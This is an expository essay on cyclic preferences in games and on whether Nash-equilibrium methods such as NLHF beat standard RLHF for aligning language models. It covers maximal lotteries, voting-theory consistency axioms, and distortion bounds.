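How much trouble cycles cause depends on where in a game they occur. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy share a shape that is narrow at the top and bottom and wide in the middle. Height represents overall strength, and width represents the amount of cyclic play among strategies of similar strength. The worst strategies lose to almost everything and the best lose to almost nothing, so there is little room for cycles at either end. In the middle are many styles of play, each good against some and bad against others.

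Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many games contain enormous cycles. In their proof, players use their early moves as a code to announce which strategy they are following, then let one or the other win according to a table agreed in advance. If each player can send n bits of information before the result is settled, any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n strategies is possible, including a cycle through all of them. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits, so the game has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. But no one trying to win would play this way, as the authors acknowledge, so the proof doesn't show that real players encounter such cycles.

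Nash clustering measures the shape by grouping strategies by equilibrium. The first group contains every strategy used in the equilibrium of the whole game. That group is then removed, the equilibrium of the remaining game gives the second group, and the process repeats until no strategies are left. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had two extra moves, one that beats every other move and one that loses to every other move. The first group would contain only the move that always wins, the second would contain rock, paper and scissors, and the third would contain only the move that always loses. The group sizes of 1, 3 and 1 are narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top.

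The researchers applied this method to nine games:

- Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Quoridor, a game of racing and building walls, on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Hex on a 3×3 board
- tic-tac-toe, and a reversed version in which making a line loses
- Connect Four
- StarCraft II

For the eight board games, the researchers generated about 1,000 players per game from standard search programs, varying how far ahead the programs looked and including some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used the AlphaStar league. All nine games had the predicted shape. Colonel Blotto, a tenth game, did not, since its groups kept growing as play improved. The StarCraft result is less informative about the game itself, because the earliest AlphaStar agents look as if they were trying to lose. Later agents trained to beat these early agents, which never trained to defend themselves.

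The experiment on population size started with the weakest strategies in each game. At every step, the researchers replaced the population's oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the current members on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training almost always reached the best strategies. No population was large enough in a purely cyclic game, and a population of one was enough in a game of pure skill. In theory, size matters because once a population includes every strategy in one of the groups, a newcomer that beats the whole population must belong to a stronger group. The groups get smaller towards the top, so a program that starts from good play, for example by imitating human experts, needs fewer opponents.

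### Cycles in human chess

Most of these players were artificial. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over one billion game records from two online chess sites, Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month. Because they could not observe strategies directly, they divided players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as a strategy. The equilibrium groups were largest and three-way cycles were most numerous at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players also are. In their training experiment, populations of 50 or more reached the strongest strategies.

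This is weaker evidence for strategic cycles than the size of the dataset suggests. A band pools many players with different styles, so a cycle among bands could come from averaging. When two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result predicted from the ratings. Results predicted from ratings cannot form a cycle, so the narrowing at the top and bottom, where games are scarcer, may be partly due to the missing data.

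Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) kept individual players separate in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Two of the three also worked on the spinning-top paper. They analysed 4.7 million Lichess games among more than 40,000 strong players and extracted the main pattern in who beat whom. When they used only pairs who had met more than 80 times, that pattern was a consistent ranking with no cycles. With fewer games per pair, the estimated win rates are noisier, and noise can look like a cycle. StarCraft players did not form as clear a ranking, even when each pair had played more than 200 games. The chess result is compatible with a spinning top, which should have few cycles among strong players, but it doesn't settle whether the cycles at middling ratings are real.

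### When the remedies are justified

The case for using an equilibrium policy as protection depends on four conditions: another agent chooses the opposing strategy, it gains when the player loses, it can adapt to the player's strategy, and it can use the strategies the player is guarding against. Rock-paper-scissors between attentive opponents meets all four. Small changes to the game show why each condition matters.

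Suppose a machine replaces Bob and, whatever Ann does, plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The moves still form a cycle, but no one is choosing a counter to Ann's policy. She should always play paper, which wins 5/8 of the time if a tie counts as half a win. Mixing evenly would lower that to 1/2.

If Ann and Bob instead both win whenever they choose the same move, Bob has no reason to exploit what he knows about Ann, and she does best to be predictable. Bob can match her every time if she always plays rock, but only a third of the time if she mixes evenly.

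An opponent who wants Ann to lose is harmless if he can't learn or predict what she will do. Czarnecki and colleagues note that people who play rock-paper-scissors competitively often know their opponent, play repeatedly and look for habits or physical signs that give away the next move. AlphaStar played online under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had much less information about it. Vinyals and colleagues therefore warn that its rating doesn't directly measure how well it would withstand an opponent who played it repeatedly and studied its weaknesses.

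Finally, suppose that Bob can't play paper. Ann can play rock two thirds of the time and paper one third, which gives her a win rate of 2/3 against either of his remaining moves. The even mixture would give her only 1/2, because it guards against a move that Bob doesn't have. The coded strategies in Go raise the same issue on a vast scale, since a player has no reason to guard against strategies that no opponent would use, even if those strategies form a cycle.

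With human preference data, an argument for an equilibrium policy as protection has to meet all four of these conditions, while a defence of it as a fair way of counting votes doesn't depend on them. If self-play or a population is used only as a training method, it is enough that training would otherwise go in circles, which researchers can check by comparing the method with simpler ones.

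## The case that the game is a voting rule

If the equilibrium policy is a way of counting votes, we can justify it without an opponent. The judges are then voters, the responses are candidates, and the two-player game is only a method of calculating the result. Voting theorists studied this rule decades before anyone trained a language model on comparisons, and they have proved that it is the only one with certain properties people may want from a fair count.

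### The payoffs are majority margins

The majority margin of A over B is the share of judges who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. It equals 2P(A ≻ B) − 1, so a two-thirds majority has a margin of one third. Doubling every payoff in a game and subtracting one doesn't change which policy is best, so a game played for margins has the same equilibrium as the preference game. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves this for NLHF. It also covers indifferent judges, whose votes should count as half for each response. Forced choices produce this split if indifferent judges choose at random, but not if they tend to pick the response they see first.

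Voting theorists call a probability distribution over options a lottery, which for a single prompt is the same thing as a policy. A lottery p is maximal if

Σₓ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y

where M(x, y) is the margin of x over y. In words, no option has a positive average margin against the lottery.

Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail. Kreweras used only the direction of each majority, so a 51% majority counted as much as a unanimous one. Fishburn let the payoff depend on the margin. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) connects maximal lotteries to the von Neumann winner that Dudík and colleagues used in 2015 for "dueling bandits", a learning problem in which a program tries two options at a time.

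In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt describe a process that reaches nearly the same result without any game. It starts with an urn full of balls, each labelled with an option. At each step, two balls are drawn, a randomly chosen voter says which option is better, and the losing ball is relabelled with the winning option. Now and then, a random ball gets a random label, so that no option disappears for good. If the urn is large and random relabelling is rare, the mix of balls stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time.

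In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the urn corrects itself. When A becomes common, C is compared with it more often and wins more votes. As C spreads, B starts to gain. The voters only answer simple questions honestly, and none is trying to defeat anyone.

### When the average overrules the majority

The voting argument is also a criticism of standard RLHF. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda rule does. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the fit is as good as possible, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the observed one. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so the scores and the observed win rates must put the responses in the same order. Ernst Zermelo had the underlying equation long before RLHF.

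Maura-Rivero and colleagues use an example with five voters and three colours to show how this can affect a majority. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives two points to their favourite colour, one to their second choice and none to their last.

| Colour | Two voters who rank red, green, blue | Three voters who rank blue, red, green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **Blue** | 0 | 6 | 6 |
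| **Green** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins although three of the five voters put blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Adding green, which nobody puts first, therefore reverses the result, even though no voter has changed their mind about red and blue. The equilibrium policy always answers blue, with or without green.

One argument for red is that no voter ranks it last, while two voters rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable options over those backed by a narrow majority, and they note the usual complaint that it rewards bland options. The example counts against RLHF only if one already thinks that a majority's favourite should win.

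Maura-Rivero and colleagues then trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from each imaginary population and used them for standard RLHF and the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. With the five voters above, the RLHF model almost always answered red when green was available and blue when it was not. The self-play model answered blue in both cases. With three voters whose rankings form a symmetric cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model converged on green.

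RLHF's choice of green comes from noise. With about 680 comparisons per pair, an observed majority can easily be two percentage points off its true value of 2/3, so one colour ends up with a slightly higher score. Because the experiment had no KL penalty, training could turn that slight advantage into a near certainty of choosing that colour. The same noise moves the equilibrium probabilities by only a few percentage points. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty would have kept RLHF closer to the starting model, but they object that the starting model's behaviour may not reflect what people want.

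The penalty creates a difficulty for the game too, because the voting theorems concern the game without it. Suppose the starting model gives each available colour equally often and the penalty has strength 0.1. Solving the formula for the penalised equilibrium gives:

| Options | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and red | 73% | 27% | – |
| Blue, red and green | 64% | 31% | 5% |

Blue stays ahead, but it no longer has all the probability, and adding green reduces its lead over red. A model trained with a penalty therefore has the voting rule's properties only approximately.

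### Merged electorates and duplicate options

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) make the strongest argument for the equilibrium as a voting rule. They ask which rules give sensible results when groups of voters merge and when some options are near-copies of one another.

Suppose two groups vote separately and the rule selects the same lottery for each. Population-consistency requires the rule to select that lottery when the groups vote together. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the merged group's margins are weighted averages of the two groups' margins. If no option has a positive average margin against the lottery in either group, none can have one in the merged group. So if the rule selects the same policy for two separate pools of annotators, it can also select that policy for the combined pool.

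The condition on near-copies concerns clones, options that every voter ranks next to each other. Cloning-consistency requires that adding clones of one option leave the other options' probabilities unchanged. Composition-consistency also requires the clones to divide their joint probability as they would in a vote among themselves. For example, suppose the symmetric cycle gains a paraphrase of A. Every voter ranks the two versions next to each other, and 60% prefer the original.

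| Response | Average win rate before | Average win rate after | Equilibrium before | Equilibrium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 53% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Paraphrase of A** | – | 47% | – | 0 |
| **B** | 50% | 44% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 50% | 56% | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adding the paraphrase of A helps C most, because C beats A and now beats two versions of it. RLHF would rank C first for that reason alone. Language models produce paraphrases constantly, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer in the data often reflects how developers sampled responses rather than what people prefer. The theorem covers only exact clones, though, and real paraphrases differ enough for some judges to rank another response between them.

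Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that is both population-consistent and composition-consistent. Their theorem applies to rules that respond continuously to changes in the electorate, rarely return more than one lottery, and select a lone voter's preferred option out of two. If a rule returns several lotteries, it must also return every mixture of them. No rule that simply names a winner or a set of tied winners, without weighted randomness, can meet both consistency conditions.

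The original proof describes an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to a finite number of individual voters and shows which assumptions are essential. For example, a rule that reverses everybody's ranking before it computes a maximal lottery meets every condition except the requirement that a lone voter never be given the worse of two options. The theorem also needs an unlimited supply of possible options. With a fixed supply of five or more, a rule can meet the conditions and still return some lotteries that are not maximal, although the paper reports that every such rule comes close. A language model's possible responses are finite but very numerous, so this gap may matter little in practice.

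The conditions are about voters and options, not players, strategies or threats. Brandl and Brandt had earlier proved a theorem that singles out Nash equilibrium among ways of solving games, using conditions that look similar. They explain that neither theorem follows from the other, so the case for maximal lotteries as a voting rule doesn't depend on the case for equilibrium play in games.

A second version of the uniqueness theorem makes the role of majority rule clearer. It replaces composition-consistency with cloning-consistency and adds Condorcet consistency, the requirement that a Condorcet winner should win outright. Without Condorcet consistency, the familiar rule of picking one voter at random and giving that voter's favourite would also qualify. In the colour example, that rule would answer blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Anyone who prefers this proportional result will reject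 Condorcet consistency. Passing these tests does not establish whether a mixture treats people fairly.

Maximal lotteries randomise much less. They always select the Condorcet winner when one exists, and in simulated elections with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of winning. Brandl and colleagues consider this an advantage because the rule uses chance only when the majority preferences contradict one another.

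The rule uses only the margins, so developers can apply it to every kind of cycle in a preference table. Brandl and colleagues note that it still meets both consistency conditions when individual voters have cyclic preferences, but their proof that no other rule does so covers only voters with consistent rankings. The reasons for using the rule are also better in some cases than in others. Fairness among voters is a reason to compromise when people disagree, but not when the conflicting answers come from a single judge who overlooked an error in one comparison and noticed it in another.

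### A way around Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's preference between two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No single person should dictate the result.

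Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, avoid this impossibility by changing what the group compares. They let the outcomes be lotteries and no longer require preferences over lotteries to be free of cycles. They do require three other things:

- **Continuity:** a very small change to a lottery never reverses a clear preference.
- **Convexity:** if someone prefers p to q, they also prefer any mixture of the two to q.
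- **Symmetry:** the strength of a preference for p over q equals the strength of the aversion to q compared with p.

Under these assumptions, exactly one method meets Arrow's conditions while treating all voters alike and allowing them any ranking of the basic options. It adds up the majority margins and ranks the maximal lottery highest.

Their example is a committee of 100 delegates choosing among four budget proposals. The rankings are A > B > C > D for 25 delegates, B > A > C > D for 20, C > A > D > B for 45, and D > B > C > A for 10. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. By the earlier rule for uneven cycles, C receives 2/3, A and B receive 1/6 each, and D receives nothing. Because money is divisible, the committee can treat these weights as shares and adopt a blended budget. A language model can't blend answers this way, so it has to draw one.

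The result depends on the strong assumption that people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better option when one option is drawn from each. Someone who ranks the proposals A, B, C, D from best to worst therefore prefers a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain. The same person must be indifferent between getting C for certain and a coin toss between A and D, however much worse D is than C. Few people would accept that coin toss if D were dangerous medical advice and C merely a dull answer.

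Brandl and Brandt prove that this assumption describes the only way of comparing lotteries that allows a method to meet the demands. If people instead weight the value of each outcome by its probability, as standard economic theory assumes, the demands are compatible only when every person divides the options into two classes, good and bad. The right method in that case is approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable.

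The assumption also implies that people with consistent rankings can have cyclic preferences over lotteries. For example, Munos and colleagues built three policies from the numbers 1 to 9, where each is more likely than the next to produce the larger number, and the third is more likely to do so than the first. Brandl and Brandt reply that such cycles are harmless if every mixture is available, because there is then always a lottery that the person likes at least as much as any other. In the number example, that lottery is to answer 9 every time.

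Independence of irrelevant alternatives also guarantees less here than it may seem to. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count it among the advantages of the game, and their experiment with green supports them. But green loses to both other colours, so it never enters the equilibrium, and removing an option that has no chance of winning never changes the result. Adding an option that completes a cycle can change it. Suppose the options are A and B, two thirds of the voters prefer A, and C then completes a symmetric cycle. The probability of A falls from 1 to 1/3 and that of B rises from 0 to 1/3, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The theorem guarantees that the group's comparison of lotteries over A and B stays the same, but not that the model will give each answer with the same probability as before.

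### Other payoffs respect majorities too

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much of this depends on using the preference probabilities themselves as payoffs. They replace each probability t with a payoff Ψ(t), where Ψ can be any function, and assume that no two responses are exactly tied. The game is then Condorcet-consistent if and only if

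Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

The payoff for losing a majority vote must be lower than for a tie, and the payoff for winning must be at least as high as for a tie. The payoff doesn't have to increase with the size of the majority.

Smith consistency is a stricter requirement that also applies when there is no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group, and a Smith-consistent method never gives a response from outside it. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game has this property exactly when Ψ also satisfies

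Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

so that one side's gain from a majority always equals the other side's loss. Probabilities and log odds both meet this condition.

In the log-odds game, if Bradley-Terry scores fit the table, the payoff for A against B is r(A) − r(B). Each player can then ignore the opponent and maximise its own average score, which is what RLHF does. The opponent's choice matters only when the table has circulation.

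How far these payoffs differ in practice is visible in the earlier population in which 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A:

| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the majority only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Margin | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Log odds | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Margin cubed | 78% | 5% | 17% |

All four games always select a Condorcet winner when there is one and never select an option outside the Smith set, so these two properties don't determine whether A should appear in a third, half or three quarters of the answers. Population-consistency is a reason to prefer the plain margin. Brandl and colleagues show that cubing the margins violates it, but only with more than three options. Someone who cares about majorities but has no strong view about merging electorates has little reason to prefer one of these mixtures to another.

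Shi and colleagues see the wide choice of payoffs as an advantage, because a trained preference model only approximates the true probabilities. To find a Condorcet winner, the model only has to put each majority on the correct side of one half, which is easy when the majority is 90% but hard when it is narrow. In a sample of 100 judges, a true majority of 52% won't show up as a majority more than a third of the time. Smith consistency also requires the model's probabilities for A over B and B over A to add up to one, and Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

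Smith consistency can also guarantee very little. Maura-Rivero and colleagues imagine a request for a summary of the French Revolution, where no summary beats all the others but every summary in a group of good ones beats every summary outside it. The Smith set might be that group. But if cycles connect good summaries with mediocre ones, the set includes both, and in the symmetric cycle it includes every option.

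### Reward training can follow the majority without a game

The colour example assumes that the data show what share of voters prefers each option. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They prove that if every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, reward training ranks a Condorcet winner first. With one label, a response's win rate in each comparison is either 1 or 0, so its average win rate depends only on how many comparisons it wins, and a response that wins all of them must have the highest average.

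The "majority" in this result is a single person's judgement. In the colour example, suppose a different randomly chosen voter labels each of the three pairs. Red always beats green, since all five voters agree on that, but the other two labels depend on who happens to be asked:

| Labels | Probability | Top score in reward training | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue | Always blue |
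| Red beats blue | 40% | Red | Always red |
| Blue beats red, green beats blue | 24% | Three-way tie | One third each |

Reward training is slightly more likely to favour red than blue, although most voters prefer blue. It follows the majority of labels, which can differ from the majority of people. The game has the same problem when it uses the same three labels. Whenever the labels contain a clear winner, both methods choose it. They differ only in the last row, where three labels from different people form a cycle even though the five voters' majority preferences do not.

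A real reward model doesn't learn from each prompt in isolation. If many prompts are similar, it can pool their labels and begin to recover the share of the population that prefers each response, and the Borda problem then returns. The colour experiment is an extreme case, with hundreds of labels for each pair. The result of Xiao and colleagues also assumes that a reward model can score every response independently, which real models can't do. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose scores are weighted sums of a response's features. It proves that Bradley-Terry training of such models can contradict a consistent majority ranking, and can even rank a response below one that every voter likes less, even when all pairs are compared equally often.

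Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labels. To make it deliberate, they propose that developers who can afford several labels per pair replace them with a single label recording the majority's choice. Reward training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win. In the colour example, blue wins two, red one and green none, so blue comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce their labels to majority votes.

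This weakens the voting argument for the game wherever a Condorcet winner exists. The colour example is a good argument against averaging the labels of people who disagree, but it contains no cycle. Taking a majority vote before fitting the scores fixes the problem without computing an equilibrium or training a model by self-play.

Even without a Condorcet winner, the game handles paraphrases better than majority labels do. When a paraphrase of A is added to the symmetric cycle, the Copeland rule gives A and C two wins each and B only one, so the paraphrase puts B behind. The equilibrium policy still produces B a third of the time.

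## The case that an unbeaten policy is worth having

A second defence of the game interprets the opponent's options as the other policies a developer could have trained. No actual rival has to play them. Choosing the equilibrium policy then guarantees that judges would not prefer any alternative to it more than half the time.

Standard RLHF gives no such guarantee. In the table with ranked majorities, it puts B first, although 60% of judges prefer A. In the symmetric cycle, for any single answer there is another that two thirds of judges prefer. No majority prefers another policy to the even mixture, but that guarantee covers the policy as a whole, not each answer it gives. When the mixture happens to give B, two thirds of judges would still have preferred A.

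### Reasons that don't need a cycle

One of Munos and colleagues' reasons for the equilibrium does depend on a cycle. When the pooled preferences of three types of people form the symmetric cycle, Munos and colleagues consider an even mixture of answers more faithful to the population's diversity than a policy that always gives the same answer.

Their argument about sampling doesn't depend on a cycle. They prove that whenever Bradley-Terry scores can't fit a preference table exactly, the fitted scores depend on how often each response appears in the data. In the table with ranked majorities, B scores high because it beats C easily. B comes first if C makes up a third of the sampled responses, but A comes first if C makes up less than about 26%, even though no judge's preferences have changed.

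This matters when developers collect comparisons in several rounds. Training after the first round makes poor responses rarer, so the second round samples a different mix and the old scores are out of date. A preference model estimates the probabilities for each pair directly, so with unlimited data they would be the same in both rounds. With limited data, the model is less accurate for pairs that seldom appear, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge.

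The argument so far supports using a preference model, but a developer could do that without computing an equilibrium, for example by training a policy to beat the reference policy as often as possible. The win rate would then be an average over the reference policy's responses, so answering B would win more often than answering A if the reference policy often gives C, but less often if it rarely does. Choosing a fixed opponent therefore brings back the dependence that the preference model removed. The equilibrium policy has to be unbeaten against every opponent, so the developer doesn't have to pick one, although a KL penalty still gives the reference policy some influence.

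### A higher average score that loses

Munos and colleagues also show that the game and the scores can disagree when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. They use the three responses with scores of 0, log 2 and log 9. If a policy can give any response, both methods always choose the strongest one. Now suppose the model can produce the strongest response only by taking a risk, so that it gives the weakest response exactly twice as often as the strongest. The two extreme choices are to take the risk every time or always to give the middle response:

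| Policy | Weakest | Middle | Strongest | Average score | Win rate against the other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.73 | 49/99 |
| **Safe** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 50/99 |

The risky policy has the higher average score, since one third of log 9 is more than log 2, but the safe policy wins more often. The safe policy beats the weakest response with probability 2/3 and the strongest with probability 2/11, so its win rate against the risky policy is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/11 = 50/99. The safe policy is therefore the equilibrium under this constraint. Munos and colleagues add that a strong KL penalty can have nearly the same effect as the constraint, by keeping the ratio of weak to strong responses close to that of the reference policy.

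A lead of about one percentage point is small, but the example shows that a policy can be unbeaten without having the highest average score. Which policy is better depends on what the scores measure. If they measure how much people value each response, with the weakest response scored at zero, the equilibrium policy provides about 5% less value than the risky one. If they only summarise how often people choose one response over another, their average has no clear meaning, and the win rate is the safer guide.

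### What the guarantee is worth to the average user

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take the view that value to users is what matters, and they still find in favour of the equilibrium. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, which is how much the user values it. Users can disagree completely. A user with utilities u(x) and u(y) chooses x over y with probability

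σ( β · [u(x) − u(y)] ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

so each user individually follows the Bradley-Terry model. The number β is the same for everyone, and the larger it is, the more reliably users choose the response they value more. The distortion of a method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns, in the worst case over all populations. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

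With unlimited comparisons, the bounds depend on whether the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is limited. They use D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), which is close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method | No limit on straying | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | At most D(β)², and at least about β for large β | Can grow exponentially with β |
| **NLHF** | D(β) | D(β) |
| **Any method with one comparison per user** | At least D(β) | At least D(β) |

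Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. That corresponds to β ≈ 4.60 and D(β) ≈ 2.34, so NLHF guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility. RLHF guarantees only 18% when there is no limit on how far the policy can stray from the reference policy.

The proof for NLHF is short, and it uses the opponent as a stand-in for the policy the developer would have liked to find:

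1. The equilibrium policy π wins at least half the time against every allowed policy. It therefore wins at least half the time against π*, the allowed policy with the highest average utility, even though nobody knows which policy that is.
2. For any user with utilities u and v for two responses, the probability of choosing the first is at most 1/2 + β(L·u − ℓ·v). Here L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve σ at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β, which is smaller because the curve flattens.
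3. Averaging over users and responses, and writing U for average utility, gives 0 ≤ β[L·U(π) − ℓ·U(π*)].
4. Therefore U(π*) / U(π) ≤ L/ℓ, which equals D(β).

The flattening also prevents any method from doing better with one comparison per user. Suppose β is 4.60 and about 10.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.05. The minority's strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one, so every comparison is an even split and the data don't show which response is special. Yet its average utility is 0.105, against 0.045 for each other response. A method can only guess, and with many responses to choose from, it will usually miss the special one.

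RLHF's exponential losses arise when the responses in the comparison data differ from those the model can give. Suppose β is again 4.60. For 96% of users, C has a utility of 1, A has 0.22 and B has 0. For the other 4%, B has a utility of 1, and A and C have 0. Suppose also that 99% of the responses in the data are C, but the model practically never gives C, so training can only select between A and B. RLHF scores these two almost entirely by how they do against C. B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.6%, so RLHF selects B, with an average utility of 0.04. NLHF compares A with B directly. A wins 70% of the time, so NLHF selects A, with an average utility of 0.21.

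The majorities rank the responses C, A, B, so this example has no cycle. It does depend on users disagreeing. If everyone had the same utilities, RLHF would recover them from enough comparisons and reach a distortion of 1, whereas NLHF could still fall short, as it does with the risky and safe policies. The proof for NLHF works for any convex set of allowed policies, so it covers the constraint in that case. It guarantees a ratio of at most 1.37 there, and the actual ratio is 1.06.

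Later work narrows the gap between the methods. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report a result by Oko and colleagues for a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. If the compared responses are drawn independently from the reference policy, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as NLHF's does, though perhaps with a larger constant. NLHF's remaining advantage is mostly that its bound holds however developers choose the pairs. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound under some ways of choosing the two responses together instead of independently.

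NLHF's guarantee is weaker in practice than the table suggests, because developers usually apply a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit. Halpern and colleagues explain that the guarantee then compares the trained policy with the best policy that is at least as close to the reference policy. A heavy penalty makes this standard easy to meet. Gölz and colleagues note that a method that always returned the reference policy would have a perfect distortion of 1 by this measure, because no other policy is as close to the reference.

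High average utility can also hide poor results for particular groups. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, whom they divided into overlapping groups by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, then measured how satisfied each group would be. In the worst-off group, the best fixed mixture of coffees would have provided 1.28 times as much utility as NLHF's mixture. If each coffee had been served equally often, the ratio would have been only 1.12. NLHF raised satisfaction overall but lowered it in several groups.

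Their remedy extends the same defence to groups of users. They train a policy that takes a user's groups into account, and require that no fixed alternative be much preferred to it on average within any group. This brought the worst group's ratio down to 1.08. The value of an unbeaten policy therefore depends on whose preferences are averaged in the comparison, which developers have to decide.

### One chooser and no opponent

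The same mathematics can describe a single person with nobody to beat. Peter Fishburn, who also proposed maximal lotteries, introduced skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility in 1982. Ordinary utility theory gives each option a number u(x). Fishburn's theory gives each pair of options a number φ(x, y), which is positive if the person prefers x to y and grows with the strength of the preference. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). "Bilinear" means that the value for two lotteries p and q is an average over independent draws from them:

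φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y), summed over all pairs x, y

The person prefers p to q if φ(p, q) is positive. If φ(x, y) is always u(x) − u(y), this is ordinary expected utility, as *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) explains. Other choices of φ allow cycles. Brandl and Brandt prove that a person's preferences have the SSB form exactly when they meet the conditions of continuity, convexity and symmetry that the two use to get around Arrow's theorem.

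Tversky's employer prefers candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the first two preferences have a strength of 1 and the third a strength of 2, a lottery that hires A with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/4 has a value of zero against each candidate. The employer therefore prefers no candidate, and no other lottery, to this one. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that such a lottery exists for any finite set of options, however cyclic the preferences. Fishburn's *SSB utility theory* (1984) builds a theory of choice on these lotteries.

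The second position in φ, which belongs to the opponent in a game, here holds the option that the person gives up. Brandl and Brandt point out that, for independent lotteries, the theory coincides with regret theory, in which people judge an outcome partly by what they would have had if they had chosen differently. They also prove that choosing a most preferred lottery is consistent in two ways that economists often demand. If a person would choose a lottery from a large set, they would still choose it from any smaller set that contains it. If they would choose it from each of two sets, they would also choose it from the two combined, including all mixtures. Both properties can hold even when preferences contain cycles.

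This gives Brandl and Brandt a reply to the trader who charges a person with cyclic preferences to swap options around the cycle. The trader has to offer the options one pair at a time. Someone who can choose any mixture picks the best lottery at the start and has no reason to exchange it. The reply works well for something divisible, such as a budget. But a lottery over job candidates ends with one person getting the job. If that person is B, the employer would again prefer A, and the trader can resume charging for swaps.

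SSB utility is a good reason to give a mixture to a person with stable cyclic preferences, but the preference game may compute the wrong mixture. For the game to compute the right one, φ must measure how strong each preference is, and a preference table records only how often a judge makes each choice. Tversky's employer always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so all three probabilities are 1. The game would therefore give each candidate a third of the weight, but under the strengths assumed above, B should get half.

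### Where there is a real rival

In some settings the opponent is real, as in the two-party election that Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton analysed in 1993. Each party chooses a platform, and the majority decides between them. If one platform beats every other, both parties adopt it. If the majorities form a cycle, any platform a party is known to favour can be beaten, so in equilibrium the parties choose at random. The platforms with some chance of being chosen form what the economists called the bipartisan set. When the game takes into account only which platform wins each majority vote, and not the margin, these are the options to which a maximal lottery gives some weight.

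The mixture depends on whether the parties care only about winning or value every extra vote. If they care only about winning, the payoffs reflect the direction of each majority and ignore its margin. In the earlier comparison of payoffs, counting the margin raised A's share from a third to a half.

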